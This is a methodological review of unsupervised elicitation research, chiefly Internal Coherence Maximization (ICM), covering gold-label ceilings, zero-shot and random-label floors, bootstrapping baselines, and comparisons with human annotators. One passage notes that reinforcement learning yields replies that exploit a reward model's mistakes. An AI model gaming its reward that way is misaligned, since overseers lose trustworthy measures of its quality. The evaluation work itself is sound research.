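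Model size also matters. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of gold labels with Llama 8B and did about as well as them with Llama 70B. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that ICM improves as the pretrained model becomes more capable. Two model sizes on one task are weak evidence of a trend, and on GSM8K ICM came within 1.1 points of gold labels even with the 8B model. It is safer to treat a match with gold labels as specific to the model and task, so an experimenter who changes either one needs a new ceiling.

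### How the experimenter's choices move the ceiling

A ceiling also depends on how the experimenter uses the gold labels. On GSM8K, Shrivastava and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B with gold-labelled examples, and accuracy rose to about 68% with 16 examples. Wen and colleagues reached 78.1% by fine-tuning the same model on 2,560 gold labels. The two groups used different prompt formats, but that difference is probably too small to explain the ten-point gap. Comparing fine-tuned ICM with the prompting ceiling would give a performance gap recovered of 1.45, but most of that apparent success would come from fine-tuning. The method and its ceiling should therefore use labels in the same way.

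Using a stronger model's labels instead of gold ones can also lower the ceiling. On the gender task, labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o led to a score of 77.0%, 3.5 points below gold and 2.7 below ICM.

Experimenters using probes also have to choose which layer's activations to read. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K, and trained their supervised probe, the ceiling, on the same layer. This keeps the comparison between probes simple, but the supervised probe might have done better on another layer, so its score may underestimate what gold labels could achieve.

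The number of labels has the largest known effect on the ceiling. GSM8K and Alpaca each have over ten times as many labelled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, the score from fine-tuning on gold labels rose by about 10 points.

They made the same change for several simple unsupervised methods. In these, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and then labels the next 512 with its updated weights. Most gained nothing from the larger set, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, close to guessing, within one or two passes through the data. One pass takes five rounds of labelling with 2,560 examples and about sixty with 30,000, so errors have many more chances to feed back into the labels. This probably explains the collapse, since generating all the labels once and keeping them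 fixed prevented it. However, with fixed labels from random few-shot prompting or bootstrapping, training on the large set still gave no better scores than training on the small one, even with consistency enforced.

That study did not test ICM with 30,000 examples. The number of model runs ICM needs grows with the square of the number of examples, so 30,000 examples would take about 14,000 times as many runs as 256. Using ICM to label only a subset takes fewer runs. For a production dataset of nearly 400,000 examples, Wen and colleagues labelled 6,000 with ICM, trained a model on those, and used it to label the rest. The same procedure on GSM8K would make a comparison with 30,000 gold labels feasible.

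If ICM stayed at 77.0% while the gold score rose from 78.1% to 88.1%, its performance gap recovered would fall from 0.96 to 0.72. Canavan and colleagues accordingly say that ICM matches gold labels "for small training sets". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* claims that ICM and several related methods match gold labels, without limiting the claim to small training sets, although its own theory gives a reason to expect such a limit. In that theory, coherence protects against overfitting when labels are few. With more labels, overfitting is less of a problem, so coherence should help less.

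### Whether large gold sets teach the model

Shrivastava and colleagues find the ten-point gain unsurprising, because larger fine-tuning runs probably teach the model something new as well as eliciting what it can already do. If a model already represents the concept of a correct solution, the labels only have to show which concept the experimenter means, and a couple of thousand should be plenty. Further gains would then come from information the model didn't have, which might be how to spot particular kinds of mistake on GSM8K or the annotators' preferences on Alpaca. On this view, a ceiling set with 30,000 labels is an unfair standard for a label-free method, which can't elicit an ability the model lacks.

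Some results from Wen and colleagues fit this view. They trained reward models, which score an assistant's replies, on 5,000 preference pairs. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the base, reward models trained on ICM's labels did worse on average than those trained on high-quality human labels. On two hard test sets, most of the reward models scored near chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Wen and colleagues suggest that a model's existing abilities limit what unsupervised training can achieve.

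But a gain from more labels doesn't prove that the model learned anything new. Even when the model already has a concept, training has to locate it from a finite sample. A linear probe on thousands of activations has thousands of coefficients, and 2,000 examples determine them only roughly. The probe's accuracy can keep rising with more labels even though the underlying model never changes.

Probes therefore offer a partial test. If a probe on the frozen base model also gains about ten points between 2,000 and 30,000 gold labels, the model already had most of the information and the smaller set failed to bring it out. If only full fine-tuning gains, teaching is the more likely explanation, though a linear probe might be unable to read information that fine-tuning can use. It is also hard to separate elicitation from teaching in label-free methods. A commenter on the blog post by Wen and colleagues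 describes ICM as aimed at a model's "true belief", perhaps with some additional learning, but is unsure how much.

The obvious objection to the fairness argument is that users want the best score available and have no reason to care whether training taught an ability or elicited it. A company that could buy 30,000 correct labels for its maths checker would score about ten points lower if it used a method that stays at the small-set level. The objection is weaker for tasks that people can't judge, because nobody can buy correct labels for them. Even then, a detector for sabotaged code could match a ceiling that was set with 2,000 gold labels on a stand-in task and still miss cases that a better detector would catch.

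Experimenters can measure several ceilings instead of one. They can train on, say, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 30,000 gold labels, plot the scores, and find the number of gold labels that gives the same accuracy as the label-free method. "As good as about 2,000 gold labels" is a more useful result than "matches gold labels", because a reader can compare it with the cost of collecting 2,000 labels. Experimenters need to tune the learning rate and training length separately for each number of labels, because a poorly trained gold model will make the label-free method look better than it is.

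### Why equally accurate labels can give different scores

Wen and colleagues tested whether ICM's results could be explained by pretrained models tolerating a moderate number of wrong labels. If so, any mostly correct set of labels would work as well as gold labels, and ICM's search would deserve no special credit. They corrupted labels at random until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels, then used each set in many-shot prompts for Llama base models. ICM's labels always performed substantially better. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because the labels fit the model's own understanding of the task.

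Suppose the model's concept of a helpful reply agrees with the gold labels on 90% of examples, and ICM finds labels that follow this concept exactly. In a prompt with 160 examples, 16 labels are wrong, but all 160 fit a concept the model already has. The model can easily pick up the pattern and should score about 90% on new examples.

Flipping 16 of the 160 gold labels at random also produces a set that is 90% correct, but this set agrees with the model's concept on only 82% of examples (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). About 29 labels contradict the concept, so the prompt gives the model weaker evidence that the experimenter wants that concept.

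Gold labels agree with the model's concept on 90% of the examples, compared with 100% for ICM's labels. In a short prompt, labels with mistakes could therefore work as well as gold labels or better, which is another way for the performance gap recovered to exceed 1.

The ranking could reverse in a large fine-tuning run. If each gold label has a 10% chance of being flipped, "True" is still the more common label among true examples of any kind, and with enough data a model can learn to ignore the flips. ICM's mistakes follow a rule, so more data with the same mistakes would only teach the model the rule better. Wen and colleagues ran their comparison with prompts, so their results don't show what would happen with 30,000 training examples.

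Shrivastava and colleagues found an even looser link between label accuracy and performance in short prompts. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one point of prompting with gold labels. Labels mattered more on GSM8K, where the model reached at most about 61% accuracy with random labels, compared with about 68% with gold labels. They also found that the prompts in the ICM code ended with a stray space, and that removing it helped prompts with random labels more than zero-shot prompts. The space may therefore have exaggerated the harm from corrupted labels in the equal-accuracy test, so that test is worth repeating with the corrected prompt, and with fine-tuning wherever the main comparison uses it.

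## Setting the floor and adding cheap baselines

A low floor raises the performance gap recovered (PGR) of every method measured from it. Subtracting P from 1 shows why:

$$1-P=\frac{c-m}{c-f}$$

A lower floor raises a method's PGR. The method's shortfall from the ceiling stays the same, but the gap between floor and ceiling widens, so the shortfall is a smaller share of it. For example, a method that scores 78% against a ceiling of 80% has a PGR of 0.93 with a floor of 50%, 0.80 with a floor of 70%, and 0.50 with a floor of 76%.

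Floors set too low have already made gains hard to judge in research on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers in that field when several groups were reporting gains from random rewards or no external rewards. For most of the seven, they found it unclear how much the training had added, because the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official releases did.

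ICM's floor was a zero-shot prompt, which scored 48% on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues tried to make this floor strong by using a prompt that Anthropic had optimised to turn base models into general assistants. They also cite the low scores as a sign that the models hadn't seen the test data in pretraining. But a base model can also score near chance because one bare question doesn't make clear what kind of answer should follow. In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of ICM's gain came from making that clear.

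### A space at the end of the prompt

The stray space in ICM's prompts matters because most tokenizers store a space as the first character of the following word, so that "I like" becomes "I" and " like", as *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) explains. If the prompt already ends with a space, the model receives the space as a separate token, which in its training text rarely came before a word and more often came before a number. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of "The capital of France is", which the model continues with "Paris", or with "1300KM from Spain" if a space is added. On ICM's zero-shot prompts, most of the likely next tokens were also numbers.

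A classifier compares only "True" with "False", so losing probability to numbers doesn't change its answer directly. Any harm would come from the space making the prompt unusual, which may make the model's preference between the two words less reliable. Removing the space helped zero-shot prompts only slightly, so the space explains only a small part of the low floors. It may have hurt ICM's search more, because the search relies on few-shot prompts, where removing the space had a larger effect.

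The usual remedy is to leave the space off the end of the prompt and put it at the start of each possible answer. The evaluation library lm-eval does this, according to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). This fixes less of the problem in languages that don't reliably put spaces between words, where *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) found that prompts commonly end partway through a token and that the model's continuations are much worse as a result.

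### The gender task with a different prompt

On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues got a zero-shot score of about 75%, while Wen and colleagues got about 65%. For many-shot prompting with gold labels, the scores were about 78% and 80%, respectively. Shrivastava and colleagues don't know why the results differ, though the prompt format may be part of the reason.

These changes shrink the gap from about 15 points to about 3. A method one point below the ceiling would have a PGR of 0.93 with the old scores and 0.67 with the new ones. With a 3-point gap, ordinary sampling error makes the ratio close to useless. It would also be a mistake to combine ICM's old score of 79.7% with the new floor and ceiling, because that score came from a different prompt. Doing so would give a PGR of about 1.6.

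The 75% score from a plain zero-shot prompt is also well above the 60% that Wen and colleagues' human annotators scored, so much of the model's advantage over people on this task is present without any elicitation method.

### Four cheap techniques

Shrivastava and colleagues listed five components that might explain ICM's results. They built cheap methods from four of them and left out the explicit search for mutually predictable labels. (Fabien Roger is an author of both their work and the ICM paper.)

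The simplest baseline is a few-shot prompt with random labels. The experimenter draws a few training examples, randomly labels half of them "True" and half "False", puts them before each test item, and reads the model's probabilities for the two words. The labels carry no information about which answers are right, but the examples still show the model the format, the permitted answers and the kind of judgement involved.

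Enforcing consistency takes predictions the model has already made and removes the contradictions. It uses a truth score, the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". For a GSM8K question with several candidate solutions, the procedure is:

1. Find the solution with the highest truth score.
2. If that score is above zero, label the solution "True", along with every other solution that reaches the same number. Label the rest "False".
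3. If no solution scores above zero, label them all "False".

Alpaca has two claims for each pair of replies, "A is better" and "B is better", and the one with the higher truth score is labeled "True". Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 1.2. If the claims were judged separately, both would be labeled "True", and one label would have to be wrong. Comparing the scores also cancels any general bias the model has toward the word "True", since that bias raises both. On TruthfulQA, the grouping of answers comes from the answer key, so gains from consistency there are partly suspect.

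Consistency is allowed only on the training data, because a person using the finished classifier may have a single answer to check and nothing to compare it with. Comparing answers would help especially on GSM8K's test set, because it has exactly one right and one wrong solution for each question.

Bootstrapping reuses the model's predictions as examples:

1. Label a random subset of the training data zero-shot.
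2. Draw a new subset. For each item in it, build a prompt from the earlier predictions, half of them "True" and half "False", and let the model label the item.
3. Repeat with the new predictions, usually with more examples in each prompt.

For their main results, Shrivastava and colleagues used zero-shot predictions as labels in 8-example prompts, then used the labels those prompts produced in 128-example prompts for the test set. For fine-tuning, they produced the training labels with 32-example prompts. Further rounds or longer prompts improved prompting by at most one or two points and did not improve fine-tuning. Starting from random few-shot predictions instead of zero-shot predictions made little difference.

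The remaining technique bootstraps only from confident predictions. Out of 512 predictions, the experimenter keeps the 64 most confident "True" labels and the 64 most confident "False" ones. The idea comes from ICM's rule for rejecting labels, which might lead ICM to label easy questions before hard ones.

| Technique | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels in the prompt | About 10 points above zero-shot with four examples | About 13 points above zero-shot with four examples | Within 1 point of gold labels with one example |
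| Fine-tuning on zero-shot labels made consistent | Almost matches gold labels | Falls short of gold labels | Almost matches gold labels |
| Bootstrapping | Little gain before the second round | Closer to gold labels with each round | Little left to gain |
| Confident predictions only, one round | Little difference | Improves accuracy | Little difference |

The confidence filter helps where more confident predictions are more accurate. On TruthfulQA, the most confident quarter of zero-shot predictions was much more accurate than average, but on GSM8K and Alpaca it was only slightly more accurate. After further rounds, the filter did little better than ordinary bootstrapping, even on TruthfulQA.

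On the gender task, random labels made the model significantly worse than zero-shot prompting, though one round of bootstrapping was enough to match few-shot prompting with gold labels. Because random labels don't always help, an experimenter should run both zero-shot and random-label prompts, with the same wording, and take the higher score as the floor.

### How much of the gap the baselines recovered

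Combining consistency with bootstrapping recovered 83–100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with gold labels on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the combination for iterative fine-tuning, it recovered 91–99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels. ICM's own fine-tuning results, 96% on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA, fall within that range.

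Prompts with random labels recovered 53–93% of the gap, and fine-tuning on the predictions from those prompts recovered 62–96%. On at least one of these tasks, a method could therefore reach a PGR above 0.9 even if its labels were no better than random.

If random labels recover a share r of the gap, a PGR measured from the zero-shot floor converts to one measured from the random-label floor as follows:

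$$P'=\frac{P-r}{1-r}$$

A method with P = 0.9 has P′ = 0.79 on a task where r is 0.53, but P′ = −0.43 on a task where r is 0.93. In the second case, only 7% of the original gap is left, so a 20-point gap becomes 1.4 points, which is too small to rank methods on a test set of ordinary size.

Someone who would otherwise use a zero-shot prompt gets the method's whole improvement over that prompt, but they could get part of it by adding a few examples with random labels. Only P′ measures the further gain from generating better labels. A random-label prompt is arguably already a form of elicitation, so measuring only from it could understate the method's improvement. A paper can therefore report both P′ and the improvement over zero-shot. Bootstrapping generates its own labels, so it should be compared with ICM as a rival method, not used as the floor.

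### One score measured from three floors

CCS is an example of how much the choice of floor can change a result. Wen and colleagues report that a CCS probe reached 63.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with 92.0% for fine-tuning on gold labels.

| Floor | Floor score | Calculation | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 13/42 | 0.31 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 60% | 3/32 | 0.09 |
| Random few-shot prompt | 73% | −10/19 | −0.53 |

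Based on the top row, CCS seems to recover almost a third of the gap, but the bottom row shows that it does much worse than a prompt with four meaningless labels.

The numbers are only illustrative because they come from different prompts. The 73% is Wen and colleagues' zero-shot score plus the 13 points that Shrivastava and colleagues gained from random labels with their corrected prompt. The ceiling comes from fine-tuning, while CCS trains only a probe on a frozen model.

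The 63.0% also benefited from gold labels, because it is the highest accuracy across all the layers tried and both ways of reading the probe. Guessing with the same selection would be expected to score above 50%. Canavan and colleagues use a better floor for probes, a probe with randomly drawn coefficients. They use gold labels to decide which of its two directions means "true", as they do for CCS, so the floor gets the same help as the method.

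### Running costs

ICM needs at least about n²/2 model runs to label n examples, or about 33,000 runs for 256 examples, assuming the search settles each label on its first attempt. Wen and colleagues report an average of 2.0 attempts per label on Alpaca, 2.5 on TruthfulQA and 3.9 on GSM8K, measured on sets of 128. At the GSM8K rate, 256 examples would take about 128,000 runs. The prompts also get longer as the set grows, so the amount of text the model processes grows with the cube of n unless the code reuses work on the parts that prompts share.

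Bootstrapping needs a few runs per label regardless of the number of examples, so its compute grows linearly with that number. Shrivastava and colleagues labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes using prompts of up to 128 examples, and in a few minutes using prompts of up to 32. On the same dataset, ICM took hours to label 256 examples.

Splitting the data into batches reduces the compute ICM needs. Searching ten batches of 256 examples separately takes a tenth as many runs as one search over all 2,560, but ICM then compares each label only with others in its batch.

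ICM's long running time also makes its performance harder to measure. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, one search takes 4–6 hours, and the survey experiment runs a search for each of 13 countries in each of four data splits. That makes 52 searches, or 208 to 312 hours if they run one after another, for one model on one dataset. Repeating them all with several random seeds to get an error bar would be difficult, whereas a linear baseline can be rerun many times with the same compute.

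### What remains open about ICM

The baselines' strong results are better evidence about the tasks than about ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap to fewer than 3,000 gold labels is "not a very high bar" on datasets like Alpaca and GSM8K. Their results don't establish that ICM is no better than bootstrapping. They copied ICM's scores from the original paper because they couldn't reproduce them with the published code, and that paper's prompts may have lowered the scores. Nobody has yet compared the methods on the same prompts and examples. The baselines also fall short of gold labels when the training set is much larger, and ICM hasn't been tested at that scale.

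It is also unclear whether mutual predictability matters. Wen and colleagues consider it the most important part of their objective. When they removed the consistency rules, the best runs were often as good as before, but more runs collapsed into giving every example the same label, which almost always happened on Alpaca. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude instead that bootstrapping and consistency are the most useful parts. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' blog post who mentored follow-up experiments became "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was replicating the work, found that consistency mattered much more, as did the words that name the concept in each prompt, such as "truthfulness".

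Neither set of experiments isolates mutual predictability, because bootstrapping promotes it indirectly. Bootstrapping chooses each new label as the most likely one given earlier labels, so the labels tend to predict one another without any search. Earlier labels also affect later ones when the model is fine-tuned on consistent zero-shot labels, because it trains on one batch before producing the next. This procedure almost matched gold labels on two tasks, the result that seems to count most against mutual predictability. When Shrivastava and colleagues generated all the labels once and kept them fixed, the method did significantly worse on small training sets, so some influence of earlier labels on later ones seems to help.

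*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a theoretical reason why ICM and bootstrapping might score alike. It defines the coherence of a set of labels by adding up the log-probability of each label given the ones before it:

$$\chi=\sum_{n}\log_2 P(y_n\mid x_n,\;\text{labels } 1,\dots,n-1)$$

ICM's mutual predictability conditions each label on the later ones as well as the earlier ones, which takes more compute. A simple form of bootstrapping labels examples one after another, with all the earlier labelled examples in each prompt. If the model samples every label from its probabilities, and the order of the examples makes no difference, the probability of each labelling is proportional to 2^χ. Coherent labellings are then common, but the procedure doesn't search for the most coherent one, as ICM tries to. Under this theory, ICM could therefore find more coherent labels, but they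 wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. The theory also fits Shrivastava and colleagues' bootstrapping, which works in rounds, only loosely.

The best evidence for ICM comes from the survey and preference tasks in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. With Llama 3.1 70B, prompts with ICM's labels scored about 8 points higher on two opinion surveys than prompts with equally accurate but less coherent labels. On the 13-country survey, the less coherent labels did no better than a zero-shot prompt. Showing the model examples therefore seems to help little by itself there, which makes this survey a harder test than Alpaca. One reason may be that the model answering the questions was a chat model, which can already answer questions without examples. However, the comparison labels came from randomly altering ICM's labels to make them less coherent. Bootstrapped labels should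 be fairly coherent too, and the experiments include neither bootstrapping nor purely random labels as a baseline. Adding bootstrapped prompts to this survey would be an easy way to find out whether ICM's search is worth the extra compute.

Work on probes has already had a similar correction. The commenter who mentored the follow-ups had first tried ICM's idea on linear probes, looking for consistent labels that a probe could predict from one another. This recovered nearly the whole gap on most datasets with 100 unlabelled training inputs. Shrivastava and colleagues later found that plain CCS did about as well on a few similar datasets. They think both methods work because each looks for a direction that separates the examples by a wide margin.

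*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov et al., 2025) proposes another label-free method that, like ICM, comes close to supervised results. The method, joint inference, adapts a model to a task and often performs on par with supervised approaches.

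## Comparing with human labels

The claim that a label-free method "beats human supervision" can mean that it does better than labels from one annotator per item, better than labels from a careful labelling operation, or better than people can do at all. Wen and colleagues have a result for each, using Alpaca for the single annotator, Anthropic's own training data for the labelling operation, and the author-gender task for the limits of human judgement.

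### One annotator's labels

On Alpaca, Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.0% when fine-tuned on ICM's labels and 65.5% when fine-tuned on human labels. Wen and colleagues call this a substantial win and find it remarkable because even people struggle with concepts as broad as helpfulness and harmlessness.

The 2.5-point lead could be due to sampling error. The published spreads of 0.7 and 0.6 points measure variation between repeated runs, not variation from the choice of test items. With 933 test items, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the two models make independent mistakes, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. If exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the items, it is about 1.5 points. The lead is less than two standard errors in both cases.

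Even a firm lead wouldn't show that the model judges replies better than people do, because the test labels are majority votes of four people, while each human training label comes from a single annotator. Suppose all the annotators have the same idea of a good reply, but each mislabels a quarter of the pairs. Voting corrects some of these errors in the test labels, but the training labels keep all of them. A method that recovered the shared idea without the errors would score higher than training on the human labels, even if its standard for a good reply were the same as the annotators'.

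A stronger human-label baseline would use four votes on every training pair, or four times as many pairs with one label each. Training on the larger set would probably beat ICM, since Shrivastava and colleagues gained about ten points from a training set over ten times larger.

One result suggests that annotators' slips aren't the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4o, taking the majority of ten sampled answers for each pair, and the model scored 65.2%. Those labels should contain few random slips, yet training on them worked no better than training on one annotator's labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that human training data limits how well chat models judge helpfulness. ICM's labels may also be easier for Llama to learn because they follow Llama's own concept of helpfulness.

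It would help to know how often one annotator agrees with the majority of the other three on the test items. If that figure were 66%, the ICM-trained model would be about as good as a typical annotator, and at 75% it would be clearly worse. Anyone with the four separate votes can calculate it. *AlpacaEval*, a tool for automatic evaluation, comes with four such votes on each of 650 examples.

ICM also beat Meta's chat version of Llama, which Meta had trained on a great deal of human feedback. This result is weak evidence about human labels for these tasks because Meta probably hadn't trained the chat model on the tasks directly, as Wen and colleagues note in their blog summary.

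### A careful labelling operation

In the Claude experiments, Wen and colleagues used what they call production-grade human labels. They trained reward models from two base models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, on 512 or 5,000 pairs of replies. Either Anthropic's human labels or the fold-based version of ICM determined which reply in each pair counted as better. They evaluated the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two replies higher.

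| Base model | ICM, 512 pairs | Human, 512 pairs | ICM, 5,000 pairs | Human, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | About 0.54 | 0.69 | Slightly lower than ICM |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | About 0.73 | 0.79 | Higher than ICM |

The figures for 512 human labels are derived from ICM's reported leads with 5,000 pairs, which were 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. This assumes the leads are in percentage points.

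Wen and colleagues emphasize the comparison between 5,000 ICM labels and 512 human labels, which represents a case where human labels are too expensive to collect in bulk. The comparison is fair for someone with plenty of unlabelled data and a small budget, but it gives ICM about ten times as many examples. On Sonnet, the two sources performed almost equally with 512 pairs each, but human labels did better with 5,000 pairs each, partly because of the results on two hard test sets.

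Wen and colleagues expect label-free methods to win once models are broadly superhuman at the task. The change between these two models went the other way, with ICM slightly ahead on Haiku but behind on Sonnet. A more capable model has more for ICM to elicit, but it may also learn more from good labels. We can't tell from two models which effect will be larger in later models.

Wen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two assistants from Claude 4 Sonnet's base model, one with the ICM reward model and one with the human-supervised reward model. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The ICM assistant learned faster and ended with about the same average score as the other assistant. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

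All these scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic had built for Claude 4 Opus. They show how highly that model rates each assistant, and its ratings could be biased towards either one. If Anthropic trained it on human labels like those used for the human-supervised assistant, it would tend to favour that assistant, and a draw would be a good result for ICM. But it is also a Claude model, so it may share biases with the base model that produced ICM's labels. If both favour long or confident replies, for example, ICM's labels would train the assistant to write such replies, and the reward model would then score them highly. I know of no way to estimate the size of either bias from the published scores.

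Reinforcement learning also produces replies that exploit a reward model's mistakes. If the judge makes the same mistakes, it will score those replies as improvements, so the faster learning is ambiguous too. Mathematics and code are the easiest categories to check without a reward model, because maths problems have correct answers and code can be tested. ICM's assistant did worse in those categories and better in those where quality is more a matter of taste. Blind comparisons by people, answer keys for the maths and a judge from another developer would make the result much easier to trust.

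An earlier version of the experiment used smaller models. The ICM reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for the human-supervised one, and the ICM assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the human-supervised assistant, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reward model as the judge. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% against the same human-supervised assistant. If the odds of winning multiply, as in standard rating systems, the released model would beat the ICM assistant about 88% of the time. Wen and colleagues expected a large gap, because Anthropic trained the released model for much longer and on far more data. "Production-grade" therefore describes the quality of each label, not the amount of training or data. For comparison, Llama 2's chat models learned from about 3 million human preference labels, 600 times as many as the largest set in the Claude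 experiments.

### What people can judge at all

For the author-gender task, Wen and colleagues hired five people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace. All were native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. They were 60% accurate on 100 test pairs and 53.8% accurate on 48 training pairs, while ICM reached about 80%, matching gold labels.

With 100 items, the standard error of the 60% is

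$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}}\approx 0.049$$

or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. ICM's score is about four standard errors higher, so an unlucky draw of test pairs can't explain the difference. The 53.8% has a standard error of up to 7 points and is compatible with guessing.

Wen and colleagues don't report how they combined the five labels for each pair, so the 60% test figure could be an average over single labels or the accuracy of a majority vote. The 53.8% training figure is probably an average, because it corresponds to 129 of 240 labels but to no whole number of the 48 pairs. If the test figure is also an average, a majority vote could reach 68%, assuming that the five people are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors. If the 60% is already a majority vote, the individuals were right only about 55% of the time. ICM is ahead in both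 cases, by 12 points in the first and 20 in the second.

The 5-point error also doesn't account for which people were tested. Five good readers with no practice at the task may do much worse than the best people could. Someone who first studied a few hundred labelled pairs would learn which cues work, and a linguist who specialises in authorship might already know some. Testing a few such people would cost little.

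Whether the hired annotators are the right comparison depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether to replace freelancers with ICM should compare it with freelancers. Wen and colleagues use the task as an example of a strongly superhuman ability, which requires an estimate of what skilled and motivated people can achieve, but they compared the model with five unpractised readers and found that it did much better.

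The human labels were also very poor training data. About 26 of the 48 examples in the human-labelled prompt were labelled correctly, which is barely better than chance. Outperforming the human labels here, as ICM did, is therefore close to outperforming random labels, which Shrivastava and colleagues found to be worse than no examples on this task.

### Where human judgement is the answer

For moral questions and opinion surveys, researchers take the correct label from what people say. A method can then at best match human labels, so the comparison can't show whether its judgements are better than those of people in general.

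Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to two collections of moral judgements. Norm Bank holds about 1.7 million crowdsourced verdicts on everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ETHICS groups scenarios by moral framework, and its makers removed those that annotators disagreed on too much. Alizadeh and colleagues sampled 2,024 items from Norm Bank and 1,024 from each of four frameworks in ETHICS, and tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

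On Norm Bank, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model, better than the chat versions of the same models managed with prompting. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models. On ETHICS, fine-tuning on human labels beat ICM's own labels, but models fine-tuned on ICM's labels caught up on most tasks. ICM's accuracy varied a lot between frameworks:

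| Framework | Model | Zero-shot | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | About 58 | About 80 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | Below 80 | About 94 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 60 |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49 | 60 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 82 |

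Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people, but the task is only to pick the better of two short experiences. Their example prompt is also muddled, since the question is which statement is more "useful" but the claim that follows is that one is more "pleasant". A clearer prompt might raise the scores.

The comparison with human labels is confounded by the choice of model, because the human labels were used with chat models and ICM's labels with base models. The human labels also appear to be the benchmarks' own. If so, they come from the same process as the test labels and serve as a gold-label ceiling. The study does not separately measure how often one person agrees with the published verdicts.

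Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 identities, giving 8,094 statements such as "women should have the right to equal pay". Base models made errors on 11.97% of the statements, chat models on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. The test measures how consistently a model affirms the rights, so a method that labelled every statement "True" would make no errors. ICM's lower error rate may partly reflect its tendency towards uniform labels, and adding false statements to the test would show how much.

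The survey experiments in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* use a group's most common answer as the gold label. With Llama 3.1 70B, prompts with ICM's labels scored 71.7% on the 13-country survey, against 71.2% for prompts with the real survey answers. The scores were 81.9% against 81.0% on a survey of American political groups, and 78.7% against 79.2% on preferences between replies. But on the 13-country survey, ICM's labels gave the other five models only about half to two-thirds of the gain that real answers gave. With ICM's labels, the smallest model, OLMo-3 7B, did worse than zero-shot on three of the four datasets.

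A few human labels can also help ICM where it does badly. For each of the three countries with the lowest accuracy, the researchers took the question ICM was least confident about in each of four data splits, fixed its label to the real survey answer, and ran the search again. Accuracy on Nigeria rose by 33 points to 70%. It was 42% with labels for randomly chosen questions, which suggests that the choice of question matters. The search had probably settled on a coherent but largely wrong set of answers, and a well-placed correction moved it to a different set. All these runs used one random seed, so luck may account for part of the gain. Each of the four labels also summarises a national survey, and a single Nigerian respondent's answer would be less reliable.

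### What to report about annotators

Papers often leave out details readers need to judge a human baseline. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. These papers gave the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of the tasks, but their language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less detail than studies that built datasets.

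A report should give the number of annotators, items and labels per item, because each affects the error differently. In the gender experiment, 500 labels went to 100 test pairs. Labeling 500 pairs once each would have cut the standard error of the average person's accuracy to about 2 points, but it would have made it impossible to take votes or measure agreement. The Decoder reports research that found a similar trade-off. With about 1,000 labels, majority-vote evaluations need many items and few raters, while studies of the range of opinion need more raters per item.

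Annotators' expertise should cover skill at the task itself, including any practice or feedback they had. For example, the 21 annotators in *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of language models as judges, were fluent in English, had a bachelor's degree and had scored above 80% on a ten-item qualification test. Selecting the best annotator after the main test does not replace screening. If five annotators all have a true accuracy of 60%, the best of them will score about 66% on 100 items by luck.

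Pay and time show whether people had a reason to try hard. Annotators for *Trust or Escalate* earned $15 an hour and could skip an item if they explained why, but Wen and colleagues don't report pay or time for the gender task. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, reports should also describe the resources people had during the test and any differences between their version and the model's.

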